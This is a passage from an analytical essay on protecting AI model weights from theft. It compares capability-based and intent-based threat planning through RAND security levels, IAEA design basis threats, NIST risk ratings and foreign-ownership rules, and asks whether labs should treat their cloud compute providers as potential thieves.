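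Capabilities-based planners also made some judgements about intent. Goss wrote that the greatest missile threat to the United States was not the combined arsenals of a list of countries including China, North Korea, France and Great Britain. He was assessing "potentially hostile" actors, and a planner who ignored intent entirely would have had to count British missiles. The Pentagon's main reason for ignoring identity is also weaker for a lab's partners. The Pentagon did not know whom it would have to fight in 20 years, but a lab knows which companies run its models and is unsure only whether they will stay friendly.

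### RAND's scale

RAND applies the capability view to AI labs through matching scales of attackers' operational capacity (OC) and labs' security (SL). Each security level requires all the protections of the levels below it. RAND expects a system at SL4 to "likely thwart" most operations at the matching capacity level, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations at its matching level.

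| Level | Operation to stop (OC1 to OC5) | Prior access or advantage | Expected result | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | None | Likely stops them | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Likely stops most | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
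| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Likely stops them | Software that makes weights hard to copy, joint approval of sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
| SL3 | An insider with far less money and expertise | Significant access | Likely stops them | The same |
| SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Likely stops most | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
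| SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years, $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | Plausibly stops most | In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues: no outside network connection, two vetted people always present, escorts for suppliers |

To decide which protections belong at which security level, RAND consulted experts and scored how feasible 38 methods of attack are for attackers at each OC level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It generally adds protection against a method at the lowest security level where the method scores above 1 for the matching attackers. Eight methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a lab needs specific protection against them only if it is aiming for SL4 or SL5.

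The scores reflect willingness as well as capability. The experts had to judge whether the attacker would use a method "when necessary to steal model weights". They were therefore assuming that the attacker wants the weights and judging how much it would risk to get them. If they thought a criminal gang could carry out an armed raid on a data centre but would not dare to, the raid would score low at OC3, and the protection against it would move up to SL4. A lab that promised SL3 would then be relying, probably without knowing it, on a judgement about what criminals are willing to do.

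Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five OC levels to research methods, which are harder to protect than weights because a thief can learn some of them from an overheard phone call. With the help of 20 experts, they list 44 ways to steal such methods, six of them new. The experts thought even an OC1 amateur could carry out several of these, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Such attacks exploit the defender's mistakes and need little skill. This supports the capability view at the lower levels, where the same basic precautions help against almost everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that labs can probably start on the first three levels now, whatever threats they face.

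### Testing the promise

A lab that promises to withstand OC3 operations can test that promise by red-teaming. It can hire ten professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and see whether they reach the weights. At SL3, RAND expects a lab to use an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. It also expects the lab to test what an insider could do.

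Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command test the most important AI systems by attacking them every three months. They would use undiscovered software flaws, physical intrusion and deception, and in some tests they would start with an employee's login details. Nevo wants government teams because commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced techniques of state hackers.

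No comparable test exists for intent. If a lab asked a partner's executives whether they would ever copy the weights, honest and dishonest executives would give the same answer.

Red-teaming is better at showing that a promise is false than that it is true, since a different team might have succeeded where the first one failed. It also becomes less realistic for more capable adversaries, because nobody will spend $1 billion and several years on a full rehearsal of an OC5 operation. To simulate an attack by a compute provider, the testers would need the provider's control over the building, the machines and the logs, and the provider would have to agree. A lab could instead set up similar machines on its own premises and let the testers act as the owner, though this would test the equipment and not the provider's data centres.

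### A compute provider has no place on the scale

RAND's OC3 covers either a well-resourced team or an insider, but a large cloud company has both resources and access. It could easily match OC5's 1,000 people and $1 billion, though it lacks the legal cover and interception powers that RAND attributes to states at OC4 and OC5. It also has far more access than RAND's example of an insider, a senior member of the lab's research team, because it owns the data center.

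A lab at SL4 may not be secure against its cloud provider, even if the provider is classed as OC4, because many of RAND's protections depend on the lab being able to trust the data centre's owner. RAND defines each category to include the capacities of those below it, so a lab at SL4 should be able to withstand 100 professionals who also have an insider's access. But at SL1, RAND lists cloud providers' data centres as a protection in themselves. At SL2 it adds guards and a visitor log, and in a rented data centre the guards may work for the provider. The lab can't count on these protections if the provider is the attacker, although confidential computing might still help.

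RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies the differences in attackers' money, skills, staff and access, and it advises readers to adapt their defences when a threat does not fit a category. Its list of attack methods includes routes through suppliers, but it does not assign suppliers a level. A lab that promised only "SL3" would therefore leave readers unsure whether Amazon was in scope, much the same uncertainty that Habryka found in Anthropic's list.

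### Where to stop

Critics of the capability view say it sets no limit on defense, because a lab that ignores intent must defend itself against everyone who could take the weights. RAND's 38 attack methods include armed break-ins and military takeover, and no company can defend itself against the latter.

Defenders reply that the lab chooses a level on the scale and stops there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present each level as the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect something against an adversary of a given capability. Davis likewise rejected a "blank-check policy" of preparing for anything conceivable. He wanted planners to estimate how well they could deal with each danger, and at what risk, and only then decide how much was enough. Even the Dolev-Yao attacker has a limit, since it cannot decrypt a message without the right key.

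This is a good reply to the charge that the view demands unlimited defence, but it does not explain how to choose the level, and intent is hard to keep out of that choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company might aim to protect its weights at level four and its research methods at level two if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. They leave the choice to each organisation's judgement, including its judgement of "specific adversaries".

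Still, a lab that sets its level this way makes one general judgement about how badly anyone might want its weights, and can publish it. It does not have to decide whether to trust each partner. The level indicates how many people and how much money an attacker could use against the lab and still be withstood, but the lab must say separately whether the attacker might also own the data centre.

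## The case for planning against what an adversary wants

On the intent view, a lab should ask who would try to steal its weights and what they would do with them, then defend against the actors it has reason to fear. The owner of its data centre is out of scope unless there is some sign that they would steal the weights, or that a theft would lead to catastrophe.

People who hold this view can accept that Amazon is able to copy Claude. They think a lab that prepares for everything its partners could do will waste money and damage partnerships it depends on.

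### Why countries do not arm against their friends

Countries do not treat every capable neighbour as an enemy. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends of the United States. He thought weapons had no meaning for policy apart from the relationships between states. He was criticising neorealists, political scientists who explain world politics by how weapons and wealth are spread among states.

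Wendt agreed with the neorealists that no state can be completely certain of another's intentions. But he could not be certain of walking safely to class either, and he still went. "Possibility is not probability," he wrote. Similarly, a lab that cannot rule out theft by Microsoft can reasonably treat it as unlikely.

In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1988) argued that states ally against the most threatening state, rather than the strongest, as the older balance-of-power theory predicts. He argued that threat depends on power, distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions. His main test was the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, but the Cold War also illustrates the point well. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, and American naval and air forces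 were far superior. Balance-of-power theory therefore predicts that most states would have sided with Moscow, but by the 1980s the American alliance had more than three times the output of the Soviet one and nearly twice the population.

Walt's theory only partly supports the intent view, because three of its four ingredients have nothing to do with intent. A large cloud company has power, offensive capability and proximity, since the weights are already in its building. Only its perceived good intentions keep it off the list of threats. Walt also explains how states behave, which doesn't show that they are wise to behave that way. Wendt himself gives an example of a disastrous belief about newcomers, the Aztec ruler Montezuma's theory that the Spanish were gods.

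### What suspicion costs

The simplest cost of planning against everyone who could attack is money. The recent security reviews found Anthropic and OpenAI too weakly protected to stop leading state hackers. A lab in that position has more urgent work than guarding against a friendly supplier. But this argument doesn't apply to every protection. Confidential computing, for example, helps against both a spy in the data centre and the data centre's owner, so the lab doesn't have to choose between them.

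Suspicion can also spoil a relationship. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how this happens between states. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. Other countries may then arm out of fear, which looks like aggression to the state that started the process.

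Jervis thought the main harm in reacting quickly and severely to another state's arms was losing the benefits of cooperation and raising the danger of needless arms races and wars, rather than the money spent on one's own arms. He quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum concluded that if Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

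A lab could fall into the same trap with a compute provider. If it demands its own guards and cameras in the provider's buildings and starts moving its work elsewhere, the provider might respond by giving its best chips to its own AI team. The lab would then have less computing power, and the provider would have less to lose by stealing from it.

However, Jervis also notes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. Encryption is similar, because it takes nothing away from an honest provider. Inspectors are more intrusive, because the buildings they enter also hold other customers' data and the provider's own secrets. The security dilemma is therefore a reason to prefer some protections over others, but only a weak reason to leave partners out of scope altogether.

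### Wanting the weights and wanting to do harm

A stronger argument for leaving partners out rests on the difference between intending to take a model and intending to misuse it. Even if a cloud company wanted a lab's weights, it would probably want them for commercial reasons. Anthropic used a similar argument to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, and Karnofsky extended it to cloud companies. Both were concerned about a catastrophe in which an amateur makes a weapon with a model's help. Very few people would attempt this, so the danger becomes serious when many people have a model without safeguards. A theft by a few insiders, or by a company that keeps its copy secret, would not give that many people access.

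Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use an unguarded model to attempt an attack. We should then expect one attempt if a million people have the model, but only 0.00002 attempts if it is limited to a team of 20 at a cloud company.

The second figure assumes that the team keeps the model to itself. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals the copy from the team and publishes it, the expected number of attempts rises to about 0.1, 5,000 times higher, and nearly all the risk comes from people who had no part in the original theft.

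The risk of a second theft depends partly on who stole the model first. A large cloud company has good reasons to guard a stolen model, which would be valuable and also evidence of a crime, and it may already have secure storage for its own models. But it might have to hide the copy from its own security staff, and the lab could not help protect a copy it did not know about. A lone employee is more worrying, because one who wants money may sell the weights to someone who wants a weapon. Anthropic's argument about harmless motives is therefore stronger for companies than for individuals, although Anthropic used it for individual employees.

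The argument also depends on which catastrophe a lab is trying to prevent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic sets this threshold with well-resourced teams in mind, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes. One such team would be enough to cause the catastrophe, so a theft would be dangerous even though it would put the model in only a few hands.

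The argument fails more completely if the danger is a rival's faster progress. Anthropic worries that AI able to automate research could upset the global balance of power, and that automating AI research alone could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly. A competitor with an ordinary commercial motive would be dangerous if it stole such a model, because it would use the model to build better AI. The competitor would not consider this misuse, but it is what Anthropic fears.

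A defender of the intent view can reply that faster progress is dangerous mainly when the developer is careless. If the rival is as careful as the lab, it matters less which of them has the model.

### Rivals under a credible safety regime

Anthropic takes up this idea in version 3.4. For models that could automate research, it recommends security at roughly SL4 and says labs should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

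This is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The changelog does not list the exemption among version 3.4's changes, so it is probably older. Similar wording covers new chemical and biological weapons, where the regime is one that enforces Anthropic's safety recommendations. Anthropic would ideally have outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It expects this to involve national regulation eventually, with auditors and standards organisations reviewing the arguments on a voluntary basis in the meantime.

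To apply the exemption, a lab would list everyone who might plausibly try to steal its weights, remove the companies under the regime, and build defences against the strongest attacker left. Often this would not change the level of security the lab needs. If the strongest attacker left is a foreign intelligence service running OC4 operations, the lab needs SL4 whether or not it has removed Google from the list. The exemption makes a difference only if Google can do something the intelligence service can't. Google's most obvious advantage is access, because it runs Anthropic's models in its own data centres. So in practice the exemption matters most for rivals that are also compute providers.

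The lab would have to judge whether the regime works, which is easier to investigate than whether Google's executives are good people. But a working regime is better evidence that Google won't misuse a model than that it won't steal one. If regulators make Google show that it can run very powerful models without a catastrophe, a copy of Claude may be about as safe with Google as with Anthropic. Google could follow every safety rule and still want to know how Claude works. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the companies need not treat one another as threats to their weights, which is a claim about theft.

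That gap matters because of what a thief would have to do next. A company that had stolen a model could hardly show it to a regulator, so it would probably run the model in secret, without the checks that made the company seem safe. The theft would itself be evidence that the company does not follow rules. (If the company only studied the stolen model and used what it learned to train a new one, the regulator could still check the new one.)

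The regime could also collapse or lose a member if a government repealed the law or a company moved its work to a country that never joined. The strongest defences take years to build, so a lab that had relied on the exemption would be exposed in the meantime. The regime also would not restrain a foreign spy working at a company it covers. Requiring every member to meet SL4 would reduce this last problem, but only if the thief keeps the stolen copy behind the same defences as its own models.

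Anthropic does not define "credible" or name who would decide. Elsewhere in the policy, it makes a related promise to match its competitors' safety if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether such conditions hold, and a lab that wanted to use the exemption would have the same problem.

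### How a partner can show what it intends

If honest and dishonest partners give the same assurances, a lab needs better evidence of their intentions. The usual answer in international relations is to look for *costly signals*, actions that someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to take.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can *tie hands* by making a commitment that would be damaging to break later, for instance one so public that voters would punish a retreat. A leader can also *sink costs* by paying at once, for instance to mobilise troops. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold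 in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds by asking when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The scheme was designed for threats of war, but it fits a compute provider's promise not to steal quite well. The examples here are hypothetical, apart from the shares:

| Kind of cost | When the provider pays | Example |
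|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Security equipment that is useful only to this lab |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Yearly inspections by an outside firm |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Shares in the lab |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A penalty in the contract |

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory. For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than one with no cost, and only a high cost made the threat more credible. The fourth kind, reducible costs, helped even when the costs were low. Judging a threat of war is very different from judging a supplier, but the result suggests that a lab should not expect a token penalty clause to reassure anyone.

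A contract can deter a provider from stealing a lab's model weights by including a penalty for theft. But a provider that cares only about money will still steal if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to the provider and the lab has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the theft. The penalty must then exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, just over $4 billion is enough. A provider that controls the building and the logs may expect to escape discovery, so the lab may gain more from better monitoring than from a bigger penalty.

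The provider would also risk losing the lab's business. Jervis describes a similar guarantee from the 1970s, when Ethiopia wanted an assurance that what is now Djibouti would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already the best possible guarantee, because the territory could not do without the revenue it brought. But Jervis thought trade was rarely if ever enough to prevent war between states with large and varied economies. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War. Amazon has many lines of business, so its position is more like Japan's than the territory's.

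Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so a theft that hurt Anthropic would cost them money. But they would bear only part of the loss. If a theft cost Anthropic $5 billion in value, an investor with a 10 per cent stake would lose $500 million, and could keep everything it gained by using the stolen weights to improve its own models. Owning shares is also poor evidence of a company's intentions, because people buy shares to make a profit, and a company that planned to steal the weights might buy them too.

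**Prosecution.** Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and executives who ordered it could go to prison. That threat bears on intent, which includes what an actor is willing to risk. An American executive risks far more than a foreign intelligence officer working from their own country, so a lab has a reason to treat them differently even if both want the weights equally. The legal exposure is not a signal in Fearon's sense, since the provider did not choose it and dishonest companies face the same law as honest ones. Nor does it guarantee that executives will obey the law, as Habryka's example of Volkswagen shows.

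No single piece of evidence like this is likely to settle the matter. In the collection edited by Kuznar and colleagues, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reports on how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied mostly on what the adversary had recently done, while intelligence agencies relied more on its military strength. Reagan's government changed its view of Soviet intentions after Mikhail Gorbachev altered his treatment of dissidents, signed a missile treaty in 1987 and withdrew from Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo concludes that one reassuring act rarely changes minds but several may. These findings describe how leaders form judgements, some of which were badly wrong.

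Yarhi-Milo thinks joining a binding institution is one way to reassure others. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, lists creating commitments and serving as costly signals among the main ways institutions might influence states. A safety regime could do both for a lab's rivals. It could punish them for breaking the rules, and their willingness to accept expensive inspections would be some evidence of their plans. A regime that is free to join and never punishes anyone would neither commit them to the rules nor provide that evidence.

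### When a lab can afford to trust

Even good evidence of intent can go out of date. Jervis warns that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side will never become aggressive. He still thought trust was reasonable where a state could survive being wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor once the aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had powerful neighbours on every side and would already be in grave danger by that point.

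Jervis also recommends splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves before risking more. A lab can do some of this by starting a new provider on an older model, whose theft would do less harm. But for the provider to run its best model, the lab normally has to put a complete copy of the weights in the provider's data centre. It cannot get them back after a theft, so for that model it is in Austria's position.

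## The case for combining the two

A lab can use attackers' intent to choose which ones to plan for, and their capability to decide how strong its defences must be. For example, a lab might see no reason to fear an order from Amazon's board, but good reason to fear a spy among Amazon's technicians. It would then base its defences on everything a technician can reach, without trying to identify which technicians are loyal.

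Governments already combine capability and intent in rules that protect nuclear plants, computer systems and military secrets. All of these rules are hardest to apply to a very capable actor who shows no sign of hostility.

### Writing a design basis threat

A *design basis threat* is an official description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to defeat. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how a government should write one. IAEA guidance does not bind member states.

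First, intelligence services, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers, and plant operators add what they have seen. The IAEA lists 20 things to find out about each adversary. Some concern intent, such as whether the motive is political, financial, ideological or personal, and whether the attackers would risk their lives. Others concern capability, including the number of attackers and their weapons, tools, vehicles, money and computer skills. Analysts also ask how many people inside the plant the adversary could recruit, force or trick, and whether these insiders would only pass on information or take part in the attack.

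The analysts then shorten the list, starting with capability. They drop any adversary too weak to cause an unacceptable release of radiation. They are not allowed to drop one on the grounds that the plant's existing fences and guards would stop it. If they did, the operator might remove the guards, since the official threat would no longer include anyone the guards were there to stop.

The analysts consider motive next. They may drop a capable adversary that seems to have neither the motive nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA says they should first consider whether the adversary's motive fits the consequences of such an attack, and whether the evidence about its motive is good enough. They should also record their reasons and reconsider the adversary if new information undermines those reasons.

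The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat even for less dangerous material if a highly capable adversary's intention is unknown. By contrast, an analyst using Singer's formula has to assign a number to the unknown intent, and a low guess can reduce the estimated threat to almost nothing.

The remaining adversaries are grouped into a few types, such as armed criminals. Each type should combine skills and equipment that one adversary could realistically have, not the worst features of them all. This guards against the tendency Lin describes for analysts who look only at capability to assume an enemy that never makes a mistake. Officials then adjust the description, usually assuming more capability out of caution, though cost may lead them to assume less. Operators can comment, but the government's designated authority makes the final decision. The IAEA suggests a review every 12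 to 18 months, or sooner if something important changes.

If a lab followed this procedure, a compute provider would easily pass the capability test. The result of the motive test would depend on the lab's goal. The provider's commercial motive could justify excluding it from the threat model if the lab wants to prevent only a catastrophe, but not if it wants to prevent any theft. Either way, the lab would have to write down its reasons and revisit them if the provider started to build a competing model.

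### What American plants must defeat

The American design basis threat, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, with silenced automatic weapons and explosives. They may also use a truck bomb, a boat bomb or a cyber attack. An insider may help them by providing information, switching off alarms or joining in the violence. The published rule does not give the number of attackers.

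The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to defend "with high assurance" against the attackers it describes. The description includes no cause, country or organisation, so the guards must be able to stop anyone who fits it. The only part of the attackers' intent it includes is their willingness to die. That is included because it affects the defence, since a plant cannot rely on such people to turn back when the shooting starts.

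The main attraction of the combined view is that officials with access to secret intelligence make the difficult judgement about motive once, and the plant gets a description it can build and test against.

The judgement can be badly wrong, however. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants had to plan for a single team of three attackers, helped by one insider who would provide information but not join the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers attacked in four teams. The NRC issued stricter orders in April 2003 and later wrote similar requirements into its general rules, according to its final rule on the *Design Basis Threat*. The revised threat covered attacks by land, water and internet but still not by air, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. In 2009 the NRC separately required reactors to have procedures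 for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

Nuclear practice supports Karnofsky's broad reading in the dispute about the word "insider". The IAEA counts anyone with authorised access to a site or to sensitive information, including contractors, and in its model threat it mentions outside vendors who can operate a plant's control systems. But the IAEA wants plants to defend against insiders, so a broad definition gives them more to do. The same definition gave Anthropic less to do, because its promise had excluded the insiders with the most access.

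### Who deals with stronger attackers

A nuclear plant cannot defeat an army, so the IAEA tells governments to choose a level of adversary capability above which the main responsibility passes from the operator to the state. The design basis threat describes only adversaries below that level. The state has to plan for stronger ones, although the operator may still help.

The United States also draws a line by who the attacker is. The NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, which dates from 1967, exempts a company applying to build or run a reactor from including measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule arose when a Florida resident objected that planned reactors at Turkey Point would have no protection against an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the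 rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

A rule that depends on who the attackers are is hard to apply during an attack. If ten trained men with explosives reach the fence, the guards might not be able to tell whether they are criminals, whom the plant had a clear duty to prepare for, or were sent by a foreign government, in which case it may have had no such duty. The description in § 73.1 reduces the problem, because a plant that can stop ten such criminals can also stop ten such soldiers. Anthropic's 2025 promise had a similar problem because it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and a lab under attack may not know whether it faces a state or a criminal gang.

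More importantly, when a nuclear plant leaves foreign armies out of its security plans, its government has an army to fight them, whereas Anthropic excluded some state programmes without naming anyone else who would stop them. If a compute provider copied the weights, the government could prosecute the provider's executives, but by then the company might already have used the model or lost control of the copy.

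A government could take on more of this work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including the nuclear one, and sketched several versions for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce to enforce standards meant to protect high-risk developers from state attackers. Inspectors would visit the labs, and government teams would try to break in. Mitch and colleagues expect this version to provide the most security and cost the industry the most. Such an institute could also decide when a lab may leave a partner out of scope. Labs now decide this themselves, and they have a commercial interest in the answer.

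### Rating a compute provider

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a more general method for any organisation with computer systems to protect. It rates an adversary separately on capability, intent and targeting (how persistently the adversary goes after a particular organisation). Each scale has five steps from very low to very high, optionally scored from 0 to 10. The guide's list of possible adversaries includes suppliers and partners as well as competitors and states.

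Here is how a lab might rate an imaginary compute provider, first with no sign of hostility and then if its leaders had decided to copy the weights. The example assumes that the lab has no protection that works against the owner of the building.

| What the lab rates | No sign of hostility | Leaders have decided to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very high (10) | Very high (10) |
| Intent | Very low (0) | Moderate (5) |
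| Targeting | Very low (0) | Very high (10) |
| Likelihood of an attempt | Very low (0) | Very high (10) |
| Likelihood of harm if it tries | Very high (10) | Very high (10) |
| Overall likelihood | Low | Very high |

The provider fits NIST's highest capability level, which describes an adversary who has very sophisticated expertise and ample resources and can create opportunities for many coordinated attacks.

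Intent is harder to rate. Even the lowest step on NIST's scale describes an adversary that wants to disrupt, take over or deface an organisation's systems, so no step fits a partner that means no harm. The higher steps depend on how much damage the adversary wants to do and how carefully it hides. A provider that secretly copied the weights would rate only moderate, because it would want specific information but not to cripple the lab. The scale does not measure how likely the provider is to try, which NIST rates separately. Habryka's guess of about 6 per cent belongs in the row for that likelihood.

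The lab looks up the last two ratings in a table to get the overall likelihood. An attempt that is "highly unlikely" but almost certain to do harm if it happens gets an overall likelihood of low. If the lab multiplied the two scores instead, the result would be zero (0 × 10), and the provider would drop out of the assessment.

The result is still sensitive to a one-step change on a single scale. If the lab thinks an attempt is "unlikely" instead of "highly unlikely", the trusted provider moves up to moderate, the same rating as a criminal group that is highly likely to attack but unlikely to do harm.

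NIST does not tell the lab how to choose that step when the evidence is poor. It notes that some organisations assume an attack is certain in the foreseeable future, while others assume that anything not yet observed is unlikely. The first assumption gives the provider a very high overall rating, much as the capability view would, while the second gives it a low or moderate one. NIST's method requires the lab to record which assumption it used, but does not settle the disagreement between the two views.

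### Cox's criticism of multiplying scores

NIST leaves users to decide how to combine capability with intent. Many analysts would multiply them. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a similar formula then used to decide which US sites to protect from terrorism. In that formula, threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds. Most of Cox's objections also apply to multiplying capability by intent. The examples that follow are not from his paper.

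One objection to multiplying separate estimates of intent and capability is that the two may be correlated, because a company that wants to steal a model is also more likely to acquire the means. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its provider has no plan to steal the weights (intent 0) and no team that could do it (capability 2), and a 50% chance that it has a plan and has hired a team for it (10 on both). The average intent is 5 and the average capability is 6, which multiply to 30. But the product is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the average product is 50. The lab would underestimate the threat if it multiplied the averages.

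Cox also objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. With NIST's scales, the choice of numbers can change which of two actors looks more dangerous. On the 10-point version, an actor with very high capability and low intent scores 20 (10 × 2), while one that is moderate on both scores 25 (5 × 5). NIST also gives each step a range out of 100. If an analyst uses the bottom of each range, the order reverses, with the first actor scoring 480 (96 × 5) and the second 441 (21 × 21). NIST warns that its likelihood ratings are scores that rest partly on expert judgement and are not likelihoods in the strict sense, which is a good reason not to do arithmetic with them.

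A third problem is that the highest-ranked threat may not be the best one to spend money on. A foreign intelligence service may score 72 and a criminal group 30, but if the lab can afford to stop only the criminals, it should spend its money on stopping them.

Cox's deepest objection was that attackers respond to defences. A terrorist who sees new guards at one site can go to another, so the probability of an attack on either site is not a fixed number that an expert can estimate in advance. NIST calls this *threat shifting* and notes that attackers may change their timing, target, resources or methods. If a lab guards its stored weights well, a dishonest provider working with the lab could wait and copy them while the model is running.

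The usual reply to the first objection is to replace scores with probabilities, each conditional on the one before. The chance that a provider steals the weights equals the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds *if it tries*. This holds whether or not the two are correlated, because the second figure already reflects the preparations a provider would make before trying. The reply is sound, but no lab has a record of past thefts by cloud companies from which to estimate the probabilities.

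A more practical defence is that analysts need some method, and the alternatives have faults too. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues reviewed a range of methods after criticism of the government's bioterrorism assessments, and thought no single method was likely to be enough.

Cox preferred models in which the defender chooses its protections by predicting the attacker's best response. A lab could ask whether a provider would still benefit from theft after outside auditors started checking the logs. This approach accounts for adaptation, but the lab still has to judge intent, because it can't predict the provider's response without knowing what the provider stands to gain and how much it fears being caught.

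Cox's criticism weakens the case for multiplying capability by intent, as Singer does, more than the case for considering both. The IAEA avoids the arithmetical problems by using capability and intent as successive tests. But an adversary can still learn what a plant has prepared for and do something else, which is one reason governments keep the details of their design basis threats secret. A lab that publishes its list of attackers gives up some of this protection so that outsiders can see what it has promised.

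### Two rules for foreign owners

Two American rules deal with owners who could do harm but may not want to. The first applies to companies that handle classified information, which the government reviews for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Contractors' duties are in 32 CFR 117.11. The Defense Security Service's *Foreign Ownership Control or Influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, "whether or not exercised", to direct its management in a way that may expose secrets, so an owner who has never interfered still counts. The second is the current companion rule for government agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, which also starts from the power to direct or decide.

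The second rule governs reviews by CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. CFIUS defines threat as "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair that security. It must also assess the weaknesses of the business and the possible consequences, and include credible evidence of the risk in its analysis.

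The two reviews ask different things of an investor:

| | FOCI review | CFIUS review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could the owner influence the company? | Does this investor, in this deal, pose a risk? |
| Role of intent | Affects the remedy | Part of the definition of threat |
| What may happen | The company cannot handle secrets until the review ends well | The investor must accept conditions, or the President may block the deal |

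A single "yes" on a nine-question form is enough to open a FOCI review, as Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328*. Until the review closes favourably, nobody at the company may access classified material. The investor may then have to give up influence, even if it is not under suspicion. A foreign owner with full control might have to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, while a small shareholder with no board seat might only need the board to resolve formally to keep it away from classified material.

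An investor under CFIUS review has to explain the deal and may have to accept conditions on it. According to its risk matrix, CFIUS can instead recommend that the President prohibit the deal.

The two rules can reasonably treat intent differently. No company has a right to the government's secrets, so the government can set strict terms for everyone without accusing anyone of bad faith. A company that dislikes the terms can do other work. CFIUS, by contrast, can stop a private sale that both sides want. Anyone who buys control of a company gains the power to harm it, so if that power were enough to justify stopping a sale, the government could block almost any foreign takeover. Requiring evidence about the particular investor limits what officials can do.

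In practice, the FOCI and CFIUS rules are more alike than their definitions suggest. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Factors* lists a record of espionage against American targets, which is evidence of intent, among the factors in a FOCI review. CFIUS often has to establish first that a deal would give a foreign investor control, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines as power "whether or not exercised". Both reviews therefore tend to begin with what the investor could do and consider its record or intentions later, the order the IAEA recommends for nuclear threats.

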